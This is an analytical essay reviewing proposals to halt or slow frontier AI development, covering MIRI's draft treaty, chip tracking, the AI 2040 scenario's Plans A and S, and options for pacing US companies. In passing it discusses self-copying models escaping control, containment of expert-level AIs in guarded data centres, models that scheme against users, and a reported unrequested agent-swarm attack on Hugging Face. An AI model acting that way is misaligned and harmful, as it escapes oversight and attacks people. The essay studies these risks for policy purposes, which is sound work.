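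Intelligence agencies would probably notice large secret projects, but Scher and colleagues concede that a small one, such as a search for a different approach to machine intelligence, might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. This is a serious weakness because progress is uneven from year to year. According to one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of average progress. An inspection system could therefore stop nearly all AI research and still miss a discovery that makes the threshold obsolete.

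Epoch AI suspects that most of the recent gains come from better training data rather than new algorithms. The draft covers this by including data selection and generation among the methods that need approval in medium-sized training runs. But many people outside AI also collect and clean data, so it might be harder to tell which of their work is restricted.

Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", and hope the restrictions will have negligible effects outside AI. This seems too hopeful for the rules on chips, because some of the processes used to make AI chips also make phone chips, and a ban on improving those processes would be hard to limit to AI.

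One precedent for secrecy by law is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, inside or outside government. Whether this is compatible with free speech remains unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing the supposed secret of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A less coercive precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Governments could do the same for AI researchers who lost their jobs because of the treaty, which would probably make them more willing to talk to inspectors.

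### Costs, power and political will

People other than researchers would also have to give something up. Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial AI, the end of the American lead, the risk that inspections leak secrets, and costs to industry and financial markets. They reply that existing AI would remain available, and that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, a far higher risk than governments tolerate from nuclear power or anything else.

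The comparison is fair, but a halt is justified only to the extent that it reduces the 10 per cent risk. If the threshold fails after six years and the research needs thirty, people will have gone through six years of delay and may still face most of the original risk. For someone who expects superintelligence in several decades, the drawbacks of a halt are also more certain than its benefits.

Some people who are sympathetic to restraint worry about concentration of power. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the EA Forum, raises the concern that international limits would centralise AI development, and that badly designed ones would give authoritarian regimes an advantage. Much in MIRI's draft treaty supports the first concern. The United States and China alone could amend the treaty, decide who may build chip factories and authorise surprise inspections in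 other countries. Countries that stayed out would lose access to new AI chips and could face military action if they tried to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but think that continuing without a halt is more dangerous. In that case, they argue, a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and perhaps one to ten people will control it. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards. Their argument is strongest if superintelligence is close. If it is thirty years away, the surveillance would start decades before the concentration of power it is meant to prevent, and there might be other ways to prevent that concentration.

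The treaty can't happen unless governments want it. Scher and colleagues say that as of mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to it. MIRI's *Summary* argues that political will is often missing until it suddenly appears, perhaps after a near miss or a surge of public support. That has been true of some treaties, but it is no reason to expect the will to appear in time.

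To make the treaty a less abrupt change, the draft describes stages that could lead up to it. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and begin tracking their own chips. Next they would open secure lines of communication, exchange confidential reports each year and warn each other of large training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test ways to check them before the full treaty took effect.

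The stages have no dates, so it is hard to say whether they fit the window. START, the 1991 nuclear treaty from which the draft borrows many of its inspection rules, took nine years of on-and-off negotiation. Scher and colleagues cite experts whose median forecasts for AI that automates AI research run from 2028 to 2033. A nine-year process that began when the draft was published would end in late 2034, after all of those dates. The treaty is therefore feasible only if negotiators move much faster than START's did, or if AI progresses more slowly than these experts expect.

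### Losing the ability to halt

Governments might become willing to halt AI only after they have lost the ability to do so. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen developments that could cause this, using the MIRI treaty as its model of what a halt requires. It sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
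|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Ways to cheat the monitoring |
| Effectiveness of training limits | Better algorithms; new approaches to AI, including longer running times | Training spread over many small sites; failure of research restrictions | None |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can run and copy itself | None | None |
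| Politics | None | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Governments lose control of hardware when chips spread to more places than officials can search. Smuggled chips leave no sales records, uncooperative countries can buy large numbers of chips, and states that expect a ban may stockpile them. The number of hidden chips matters more than their share of the total. If 99 per cent of the world's chips were in known data centres, the last 1 per cent might still be enough for a dangerous training run. Barnett is less worried about new chips, because a very different way of making them would take decades to mature.

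Training limits fail when someone can build a dangerous model without a large monitored cluster. Better algorithms would eventually make this possible, as the calculation above shows. Developers could also link many small, legal clusters over the internet, or make a model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem after training. Governments could counter linked clusters by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but a skilled group might hide it.

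The political group includes lobbying by AI companies, voters who depend on AI at work or as a companion, and countries that refuse inspections. A war between the United States and China would rule out even basic talks. If more countries became major AI powers, talks would still be possible, but an agreement would be harder to reach because each would have to consent.

Most objections to a treaty are political, but so are three of the four developments that Barnett calls reversible. A new government can overrule the companies, and a frightened one can let inspectors in, but nobody can make researchers forget an algorithm. A government that waits for the politics to improve may therefore find that the treaty no longer works by the time it has political support.

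The ratings are Barnett's own rough judgements, so the general pattern is more convincing than any single rating. For example, he rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but writes elsewhere in the paper that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible.

### Why a trained model is harder to contain

Barnett's strongest argument for acting early is about what happens after someone has trained a "catastrophically dangerous" model. He defines the term broadly, to include models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, substantially help to develop a model that could, or be modified to do either. An AI that automates AI research would count even if it were otherwise harmless. On this definition, the window for acting early closes well before superintelligence arrives.

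Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Governments can prevent the training by watching a limited number of very large buildings, but to prevent people from using the finished model, they would have to watch every small cluster that could run it. MIRI's treaty leaves clusters of up to sixteen chips alone, and Barnett thinks a dangerous model would very probably fit on a cluster that small.

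If the United States trained a dangerous model, regretted it and deleted every copy, it could not prove to China that it had done so. The largest openly available models have about one terabyte of weights (the numbers that training produces), which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Developers also run many copies at once during training and save versions along the way. China would have to assume that a copy survived, and might train its own model in response. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

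If the developer published the model's weights or a thief leaked them, controlling the model could become effectively impossible. A model that could copy itself and find its own computers would be even harder to control. Barnett cites a report by the research organisation RAND on extreme responses, including shutting down the internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. He thinks even these might fail.

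Some of this depends on present technology. If future models needed thousands of chips to run as well as to train, large data centres would remain the place to control them. Barnett notes that dangerous abilities that come from very long running times may be feasible only on large clusters. But that would help with control only if the same abilities could not be trained into a smaller model.

### Preparing without deciding to halt

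Barnett recommends several measures that governments could take without deciding whether a halt is necessary:

- Find out where existing AI chips are, act against smuggling, and require new chips to report their location.
- Encourage small customers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips.
- Use export controls to keep chip manufacturing in a few countries that would be likely to accept inspections.
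- Pay for research on devices that can tell training from ordinary use and withstand attacks by a state.
- Make AI companies report their models' abilities, their chips and any incidents, and protect employees who expose wrongdoing.
- Exchange information with China about data centres and the abilities of new models.

He describes the costs as relatively small. That is plausible for reporting rules, research and diplomacy, which would also be useful for ordinary regulation. But with limits on sales and exports, chipmakers would lose customers and some countries would depend on others for computing power. Moving small users to large data centres would also give more business to big technology companies, some of which develop AI. Barnett lists the influence of AI companies among the things that could prevent a halt.

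If states that expect a ban are likely to stockpile chips, visible preparations for one could also provoke some of the stockpiling they are meant to prevent. A government could reduce this risk by tracking chips before it talks publicly about restricting them, but secrecy would make it harder to build trust with rivals.

The measures would shorten setup time, which is the treaty's greatest need. But almost nothing on the list slows algorithmic progress, which Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse. If governments spend three years preparing and M is 1,000 at the start, then at g = 3 they would finish with good records of the world's chips and a threshold that would last another 3.3 years. At g = 60, they would finish too late to use a threshold of this kind, even with good records.

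Governments are therefore supposed to watch AI's abilities closely and stop before anyone trains a dangerous model. Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are and that existing tests often miss important abilities, so he concludes that governments should act early. The same uncertainty makes it hard to judge how urgent his case is, since nobody can measure how much time is left to act.

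Governments would have to do much less to prepare for a halt than to carry one out, and preparation appeals to people who would not support a halt today. The EA Forum essay, although it raises concerns about power and overhang, argues for trying hard to gain the ability to steer or restrain AI. Croy's objection about the burden of keeping options open still applies. The option also protects nobody unless some government eventually uses it, and by then AI will probably be more profitable and more people will depend on it.

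## AI 2040: a slow decade or an immediate stop

MIRI's treaty might have to last decades. The AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, doubts that a deal between the United States and China would hold that long. It wants the two countries to slow AI down and use the time to build better AI under inspection, before the deal has much chance to fail. The project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, calls this approach Plan A and follows it year by year until superintelligence arrives in 2040.

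The scenario is a recommendation. Its six authors assume that the US government makes good decisions while China and everyone else behave as they realistically might, and then try to predict what would follow. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide to the scenario and its supplements, reports that the authors give Plan A a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening.

In the scenario, if the race continues, AI automates coding in early 2030 and beats top human experts at virtually everything by the end of that year. Superintelligence follows within months. In Plan A, the American president proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Both countries declare their chips and stop training new models for about a year. From 2030 companies can train again, under a limit on the models' abilities that the two governments raise together. The models reach the level of top human experts by about 2035.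 The governments then keep the limit at that level while researchers use the models to work on alignment, and a cautious expansion to superintelligence begins in 2040.

### What each plan buys

AI 2040 compares Plan A with four other choices open to the United States in 2029. Eli Lifland, one of its six authors, estimated how long takeoff would last under most of them, measured from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over from humans.

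| Plan | What happens | Length of takeoff | Lifland's chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Authors' chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China slow down together and inspect each other | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The United States sabotages Chinese AI and spends the longer lead on safety | About 3 years with physical attacks, 2 with cyberattacks alone | 50% | 8–15% |
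| C | The leading American company spends part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
| S | The world stops developing more capable AI for at least a few years | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

Lifland calls these numbers rough guesses, and says he is confident only that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. Still, he evidently thinks other things matter besides time, because he gives Plan C a 15-point better chance of avoiding a takeover than Plan D, though it lasts only about five weeks longer. Most of that gain presumably comes from devoting more resources to safety, since companies in Plan D may devote as little as 1 per cent of theirs to it.

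Takeoff lasts six times as long in Plan A as in Plan D, but the plans differ far more in how much safety research gets done. According to Hamamoto, Lifland expects safety researchers to do about a million years of work in total under Plan A, compared with 200 under Plan D. They would also have about 200,000 times as much computing power. If those figures are even roughly right, how people use the extra years matters more than how many they get.

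Of the five plans in AI 2040, Plan S is the closest to what MIRI wants. In this scenario, a new president seeks a worldwide moratorium and China agrees. Governments track most existing chips and ban research into better algorithms, but people can keep using current models. Progress becomes at least ten times slower. In the discussion under the announcement, one author, speaking for the AI Futures Project, said that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

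### Checking the deal

Plan A has to work between two governments that each expect the other to cheat. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, describes the checks in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move them all into licensed data centres that the other side can audit.

New chips would be easier to track than existing ones, as in MIRI's treaty. To find the existing ones, governments would start with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, worth about $100 million. Within a year they would account for every company with more than about 2,800. They would still be unable to trace roughly 1 per cent of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no records of their customers or because somebody had retired the chips. Satellite images would locate about half of the missing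 chips in data centres. To find the rest, both governments would offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who came forward.

Alexander says the team expects to locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. In the scenario, each side becomes confident by the end of 2029 that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent. Either result would be remarkable for one year's work. The standard is still less demanding than that of MIRI's draft, which would eventually register clusters of just over sixteen chips. Plan A can tolerate small hidden clusters because the legal data centres would be much larger and keep growing.

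The auditors then need to know what the chips are doing. Alexander says that equipment for monitoring the data centres would take one to two years to get ready, which is quicker than Scher and colleagues expected for the devices in MIRI's treaty. Plan A deals with the delay by stopping all new training at the start, because checking that nobody is training anything is easier than checking that everyone is training only what the rules allow. Simple devices in each data centre would confirm that the chips were only running existing models.

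If the better equipment took five years, the governments would have to either extend the stop, which would turn Plan A into something like Plan S, or restart training with weaker checks. Building the equipment before 2029 would avoid this choice. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* acknowledges that a delay would make the plan slower, riskier and more expensive.

None of this makes the two governments want the same deal. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, an essay on Substack, points out that Plan A attracts China by giving Chinese companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to accept. But if the deal preserved the American lead, China would see it as a way of holding China back. Plan A's authors reply that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement for it, and that it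 also worries about losing control of AI. This gives China a reason to sign, but it is less clear why the United States would, except that the authors assume it acts wisely. Bargaining over the lead could easily take longer than the single year the scenario allows.

### Why not go slower

Once the deal is in place, the two governments could in principle take fifty years, but Alexander gives three reasons to finish within a decade or two.

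The deal may collapse, as arms-control treaties often do. If it ended after fifty years and nobody had learned to control superintelligence by then, the race to build it would start again.

Alexander says the team calculates that a secret Chinese project using the missing 1.5 per cent of chips would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. One reader found this baffling, since in the scenario the open race reaches superintelligence within about a year of the pause. The AI Futures Project replied that the secret project would be much slower because it would have only about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with some 200 million in the world at the start of 2029.

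The 98.5 per cent figure would leave 3 million of the 200 million chips missing, which is more than the 500,000. The difference makes sense if smugglers and private owners hold most of the missing chips, but a government that had prepared for years might have more than 500,000. Its chips would wear out, though, and would be hard to replace with inspectors in every factory. A commenter thought that most would fail after about five years of use.

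Better chips and algorithms make cheating easier, and they also make MIRI's compute threshold less effective over time. Alexander expects inspections to fail once a university department's computers can train dangerous AI. He thinks governments can slow this progress with little disruption, but that stopping it altogether could require authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown.

Algorithmic progress could also make hidden chips dangerous sooner. According to a comment posted on the scenario team's behalf under Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a survey of responses to the scenario, a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. If algorithmic efficiency kept improving threefold a year and the secret project got the full benefit, it would make up that difference in about three years.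 For the project to stay behind for ten years, the improvement would have to stay below about 1.4-fold a year. This calculation is much cruder than the scenario's own model, which gives a secret project only about a 10 per cent chance of matching top experts undetected before 2040, but it suggests that this low figure relies on a sharp slowdown in algorithmic progress.

Plan A aims for that slowdown by making progress depend on larger data centres, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm. Companies would have to publish their algorithms but keep their models' weights secret. Since rivals could copy any discovery at once, companies would have less reason to pay for research. But secret projects could read the publications too, and some researchers would work harder if they were free to publish. A commenter who had interviewed Romeo Dean, another co-author,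 said Dean accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators.

Outside the main text, Alexander argues that advanced AI might help prevent other catastrophes, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He argues that as alignment research makes AI safer, waiting longer must eventually add more danger than it removes. He thinks this is decades away.

### How long the deal might last

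The choice between Plan A and Plan S depends mainly on how likely the deal is to collapse. Lifland estimates a roughly 35 to 40 per cent chance that the deal will dissolve or become badly impaired within five years, with each outcome accounting for about half of the risk. He stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

Lifland gives no figure for ten years. On his estimate, the deal has a 60 to 65 per cent chance of surviving its first five years. If the risk stayed constant, its chance of surviving ten years would be between 0.60² and 0.65², or 36 to 42 per cent, which means a 58 to 64 per cent chance of failure. Over thirty years, the chance of failure would be 92 to 95 per cent. Lifland does not make these extrapolations himself.

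The risk may well not be constant. The comment under Mowshowitz's survey puts the chance of the deal dissolving or becoming significantly degraded by 2040 at more like 50 per cent. Combined with Lifland's estimate, this would mean that a deal that survived its first five years had only about a 17 to 23 per cent chance of failing in the next five. The risk could plausibly fall, since by then inspectors would have experience and both countries would have built their industries around the rules. It could also rise, because governments would have to hold back during the 2035 pause just when AI was becoming most valuable.

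If the risk of a deal collapsing falls quickly over time, a long halt becomes much more realistic. Someone who thinks a deal that survives five years will probably survive thirty has less reason to hurry than Lifland does.

### Using the time to build better AI

Lifland concludes that governments should let AI improve during the deal for as long as they can be highly confident that this is safe. Better models could do useful alignment research and improve how governments make decisions. Researchers could also study systems closer to the ones they are worried about, as supporters of a surgical pause want. If Plan S collapsed after three years, people would be better off than if they had raced from the beginning, but they would have got much less useful work out of AI than in three years of Plan A.

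He also guesses that Plan S is somewhat more likely to collapse, because it would go without the better AI that could help people invent ways to stabilize the deal. He isn't confident about this, since progress in AI could also upset the balance between the two countries.

The comparison between the two plans depends heavily on how long the deal lasts. Suppose alignment needs thirty years of research at today's pace, Yudkowsky's lower estimate, but only ten with the help of better AI. Suppose also that a deal achieves nothing if it ends early. Plan S succeeds if the deal lasts thirty years. Plan A succeeds if it lasts ten and nobody loses control of the more capable AI in the meantime. The last column of the table gives the chance of losing control at which the two plans are equally good.

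| Chance that the deal fails in any five years | Chance that it lasts 10 years | Chance that it lasts 30 years | Risk of losing control at which Plans A and S are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 74% | 19% |
| 20% | 64% | 26% | 59% |
| 35% | 42% | 8% | 82% |
| 40% | 36% | 5% | 87% |

At Lifland's rates, Plan A is better even if building more capable AI is extremely dangerous, because Plan S would almost certainly run out of time. If the deal is very durable, Plan A is better only when the danger is below about one in five. Lifland says that if the risk of collapse were very low, the two plans would be close in value and Plan S might be better.

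The result also depends on AI speeding up the research. One critic replied to Lifland that the tasks current AI does well, or soon will, are not the bottlenecks in alignment research. If that is right and the work still takes thirty years, Plan A has to last as long as Plan S, with the added danger of more capable AI. Plan S is then the better plan at any rate of collapse. Whether AI can do alignment research therefore matters at least as much as how long treaties last.

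Assuming that a broken deal achieves nothing is too pessimistic. Lifland gives Plan A a 72 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover, which is higher than its chance of lasting ten years at a constant rate of breakdown. He must therefore think that many broken or weakened deals would still end well.

A collapse of the deal could also leave the world worse prepared, through the same overhang problem as the six-month pause but on a much larger scale. By 2034 in the scenario, the world has computing power equal to 60 billion H100s, about 300 times as much as in early 2029. If the deal ended then and those chips kept running, the new race would be far faster than the one the deal had interrupted.

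Plan A is designed to ensure that the chips don't survive if the deal ends. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, each within reach of the other's armed forces. If the deal ended, the United States and Canada would move to seize the Chinese centres, and China would destroy its own chips before they could. The roles would be reversed in Mongolia. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, argues in a supplement that building so many data centres is a good idea only if faster progress brings large benefits, verification is reliable and the destruction would really happen. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* draws attention to these conditions. The last condition looks especially doubtful, because the deal is most likely to end in a crisis, when both governments would badly want to keep their chips.

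### The case for a simple stop

Supporters of Plan S reply that it is much easier to carry out. It bars anyone from training a more capable model until there is a very strong consensus that doing so is a good idea. Under Plan A, officials have to decide repeatedly how much more capable the next model may be, based on safety cases, which are developers' detailed arguments that their systems are safe. Telling a good safety case from a bad one is close to an unsolved problem, and officials would have to do it while companies pressed for permission to continue.

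A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined how this could go wrong. An Indian company publishes a training method that makes its model smoother to use, and a lenient regulator approves it. Academics suspect that the method has also made the model more intelligent, though standard tests don't show it. The American regulator has only 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time it has raised the matter with India, several companies have copied the method and nothing terrible has happened, so everyone lets it pass. A month later, there are signs that the method makes models more inclined to scheme against their users. Presidents and prime ministers then have to decide whether to risk a diplomatic crisis over an ambiguous test score. The commenter thought that this kind of regulation would slow algorithmic progress by no more than a factor of two.

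In this invented story, the system can fail without anyone being wicked or stupid. Under a plain stop, the Indian company would have broken the rule by training a better model at all, whether or not anyone could measure the improvement. A stop would leave fewer hard cases but wouldn't remove them all, because MIRI's draft still leaves officials some judgements about research.

A stop also preserves a Schelling point, a line that people can agree on without bargaining because it stands out from the alternatives. "No new models" is such a line. A ceiling that rises every few months lacks this advantage, and after several increases governments will find it harder to explain why the next one is the dangerous one. The same critic who doubted AI's usefulness for alignment argued that allowing new models might weaken the deal, which is the opposite of Lifland's guess. Supporters of a stop can point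 to human cloning, where a fairly simple prohibition has held. It is an encouraging example but not a very close one, because cloning has never offered the prospect of profits or military power comparable to AI's.

Plan A also takes greater risks with the AI itself. From the mid-2030s, enormous numbers of expert-level systems would be at work, and some of them might not share their makers' goals. The plan relies on controlling them in guarded data centres, with network connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Guards would search people for storage devices, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. Another commenter on Mowshowitz's survey thought that no amount of regulation could contain millions of minds that clever. The precautions would also have to work in dozens of companies for years. A stop at today's level would leave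 people with systems they already know something about.

Lifland agrees that the first phase of Plan S is simpler and harder to get wrong, and that Plan A carries a higher risk of catastrophe from someone raising the ceiling too fast. But a temporary halt will eventually require the same judgements about which models are safe. His preferred version of Plan S halts development for at least three to five years and then resumes it slowly. Officials would have more time to learn, and the industry could have less momentum when they start, but they would still have to learn to judge safety cases.

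A stop might be less vulnerable to collapse if the two countries destroyed a large share of their AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip the factories, as a reader suggested in the thread under the announcement. The reader expected that if the deal later failed, rebuilding all this and training leading models again would take ten to twenty years, which would leave time to negotiate another deal. Another commenter noted that Plan S as written lets chip production and chip research continue, so a collapse after several decades would start a much faster race.

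One author thought the demolition idea could plausibly be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about a secret project with 100,000 chips. Such a project would be insignificant beside Plan A's vast legal data centres, but could become powerful in a world that had given up most of its computing. The reader replied that governments frightened enough to blow up their own factories would be unlikely to start such a project and very likely to bomb anyone else's. This seems right for the first years, but less certain for governments that come to power twenty years later and may not share the fear.

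### If AI arrives sooner or later than planned

Plan A's many dates all assume that superintelligence would otherwise arrive around 2030. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, which is otherwise enthusiastic, criticizes the plan's authors for saying little about what happens if progress is slower than they expect.

In the thread under the announcement, a member of the AI 2040 team explained how the plan would change if safety proved harder. If alignment took longer, the scenario would be much the same but stretched over more years. If the control methods failed at a lower level of ability, the pause would have to come at that level. Alexander reports that the team would also recommend going slower or faster in the 2030s if its calculations changed. This is sensible guidance for adjusting an existing deal, but it doesn't cover when governments should make one.

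If superintelligence would arrive in 2045 without a deal, an agreement signed in 2029 would have to survive until the mid-2040s to be in force when it was first needed. If Lifland's risk figure stayed constant, the agreement would have only a 22 to 27 per cent chance of lasting fifteen years. Governments would do better to build the verification equipment and sign much later. Alexander concedes that if AI is on course to produce only some impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and none of this matters much. But he leaves out the cost of having moved the world's chips, stopped training for a year and built data centres in Mongolia for no good reason.

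Faster progress would be worse for the plan. Hamamoto reports that in September 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told a US Senate subcommittee there was about a 50 per cent chance that AI would automate all of AI research by the end of 2028. In the scenario, AI becomes the main issue of the 2028 presidential election and negotiations follow in 2029. If Kokotajlo's date is right, AI research would already be automated when the negotiations began, and without a slowdown superintelligence could be less than a year away. In that case, a year of declarations and inspections would take too long.

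Kokotajlo and his colleagues have partly adjusted to this. In August 2026 they suggested that it may be better in practice for Washington to regulate American companies first and then try to extend the rules to other countries.

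## Slowing the United States alone

A slowdown limited to American companies needs no treaty, so Washington could set one up much sooner than Plan A or MIRI's halt. It would also end much sooner, because Chinese companies could keep working and eventually catch up.

### The letter and Amodei's essay

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for a deliberate slowdown, a request that would not require anyone to slow down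 yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and about a tenth of Anthropic's staff signed it, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The signatories don't all want the same thing. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. His colleague Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate".

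Ball's version makes sense only if AI is about to speed up enormously. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst who supports preparing for a slowdown, expects fully automated research to make improvements that recently took three to six months at least once a day. If a government limited companies to one such improvement a month, it would slow them about thirtyfold, but they would still be moving three to six times as fast as they do now. Someone who doesn't expect this acceleration would see the same rule as no restriction.

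The letter asks for government help because, according to Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no company can risk slowing down alone. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, disagrees. He thinks the situation is now so dangerous that stopping is rational for any one company, and that each company that stops makes it easier for the next to stop.

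In September, Amodei went further than the letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must actually slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

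Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, common limits agreed among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Anthropic immediately committed to the first. Amodei stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spent it on alignment. He argued that researchers would have had nothing useful to do with extra time in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive anybody or act coherently on their own. His position is close to the case for a surgical pause, except that he thinks the moment has arrived.

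### Four ways to slow American companies

Neither document explains what a company would have to stop doing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which the team wrote in about a week after the letter appeared, offers four options. It suggests starting with the simplest and moving to the more demanding ones, using only one of the middle two.

| Option | How soon it could start | When it slows progress most |
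|---|---|---|
| Stop improving the most capable models | Almost immediately | Whenever the government imposes it |
| Reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research | A small pilot now, the full shares once auditors are in place | Early in takeoff |
| Let only models at least nine months old assist AI research | Once auditors can recognise AI research when they see it | Later in takeoff, and most if takeoff is fast |
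| Cap the risk that each company may run | Last, because it needs trusted assessors and methods | Late in takeoff, if the assessors judge well |

The simplest way to enforce a stop would be to make companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. They could keep selling existing models but would have no compute left to train new ones. They might prepare by generating training data before the stop, and their engineers could still find ways to run models more cheaply. The AI Futures Project regards the stop as a temporary measure until better rules are ready.

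The rule on compute shares would leave a little room for progress. The suggested version would reserve at least 70 per cent of a company's compute for serving customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish nearly all the safety work, so a company that used its safety compute to improve its products would pay for the work alone while its rivals shared the benefit. Auditors therefore wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety. The team still assumes that the safety work would speed up progress about as much as another 5 per cent of compute would. The team would begin with a safety share of about 5 per cent, so that misusing all of it would do little harm.

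A fixed share adds most of its time early in takeoff, when extra time is less valuable. Suppose it makes progress three times slower throughout, and that at full speed the first stage of takeoff would last twelve months and the final stage one month. The fixed share would then add two years to the first stage but only two months to the last, when the AI is most dangerous and most useful for alignment research.

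The nine-month rule does better in this respect because it weakens the feedback that makes takeoff accelerate. At the recent pace, a nine-month-old model is one and a half to three of Hammond's improvements behind the newest model. If companies were making one such improvement a day, it would be about 270 behind. The rule should keep them from reaching that pace, since the newest models couldn't help build their successors. Someone who doubts that AI will speed up its own development could accept the rule fairly easily, because they would expect it to change little.

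It does need auditors who can tell from what a model is doing whether it is helping with AI research. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post wrote that nobody has defined when a model's training ends, which matters a lot if the nine months start then. The reader also worried that abilities would build up in the newest models without real-world feedback on whether those models were aligned.

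Under a cap on risk, outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would end in catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum. A company could stay below it by slowing down, choosing a safer but less efficient design, or withdrawing a model that had misbehaved. In August the team considered this the ideal arrangement if governments could run it well. It admitted that companies would put pressure on the assessors and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. A compute share is much harder to abuse because it is the same for everyone.

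By December the team had become more sceptical of this approach. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, preferred to limit the compute that companies use for AI research. Simpler rules seem better for a government that is short of time. But Fist, Khan and colleagues, writing for the think tank Institute for Progress in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want danger thresholds and incentives to move resources out of the riskiest research. They say these will be impossible without preparation now, though they aren't certain that a slowdown would do more good than harm.

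### Who could order it

The AI Futures Project claimed that the US government could require a slowdown today "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time". That may be true of the engineering, but a reader commenting on the post replied that no law lets anyone require one.

He considered two existing laws. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president economic powers in an emergency, but in *Learning Resources v. Trump* the Supreme Court held by six to three that these do not include peacetime tariffs. The Court counted it against the president that none of his predecessors had used the act that way. The Defense Production Act was written to make factories produce more, and using it to make data centres do less would also be new. Nobody has used either law to slow a technology, so any prediction of how a court would rule is a guess.

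Even with a valid law, an agency usually needs 12 to 24 months to publish a draft rule, answer comments and issue the final version, and a single judge can then suspend it. If Congress had to pass a new law first, the reader expected the whole process to take four to six years, which from August 2026 means 2030 to 2032. His examples of fast legislation were the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which passed about eight months after Enron collapsed, and the Dodd-Frank Act, which passed about fifteen months after the financial crisis. If Congress moved as fast as it did on Dodd-Frank, and setting up an agency took no time, a rule would be ready between late 2028 and late 2029.

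Other readers thought this was far too slow for an emergency. They pointed out that Congress passed bills within days after the September 11 attacks and during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the executive branch was already giving orders to AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its abilities. These cases show that the federal government can act quickly against a product, but they are weaker evidence that it could control research inside a company, where most of a takeoff would happen.

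Companies could try to agree among themselves, but competition law makes some agreements risky. Hammond suggests using another part of the Defense Production Act, section 708, to give an industry group a narrow exemption for sharing safety practices and coordinating delays. Amodei also wants voluntary standards to go ahead while legislators work, because "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

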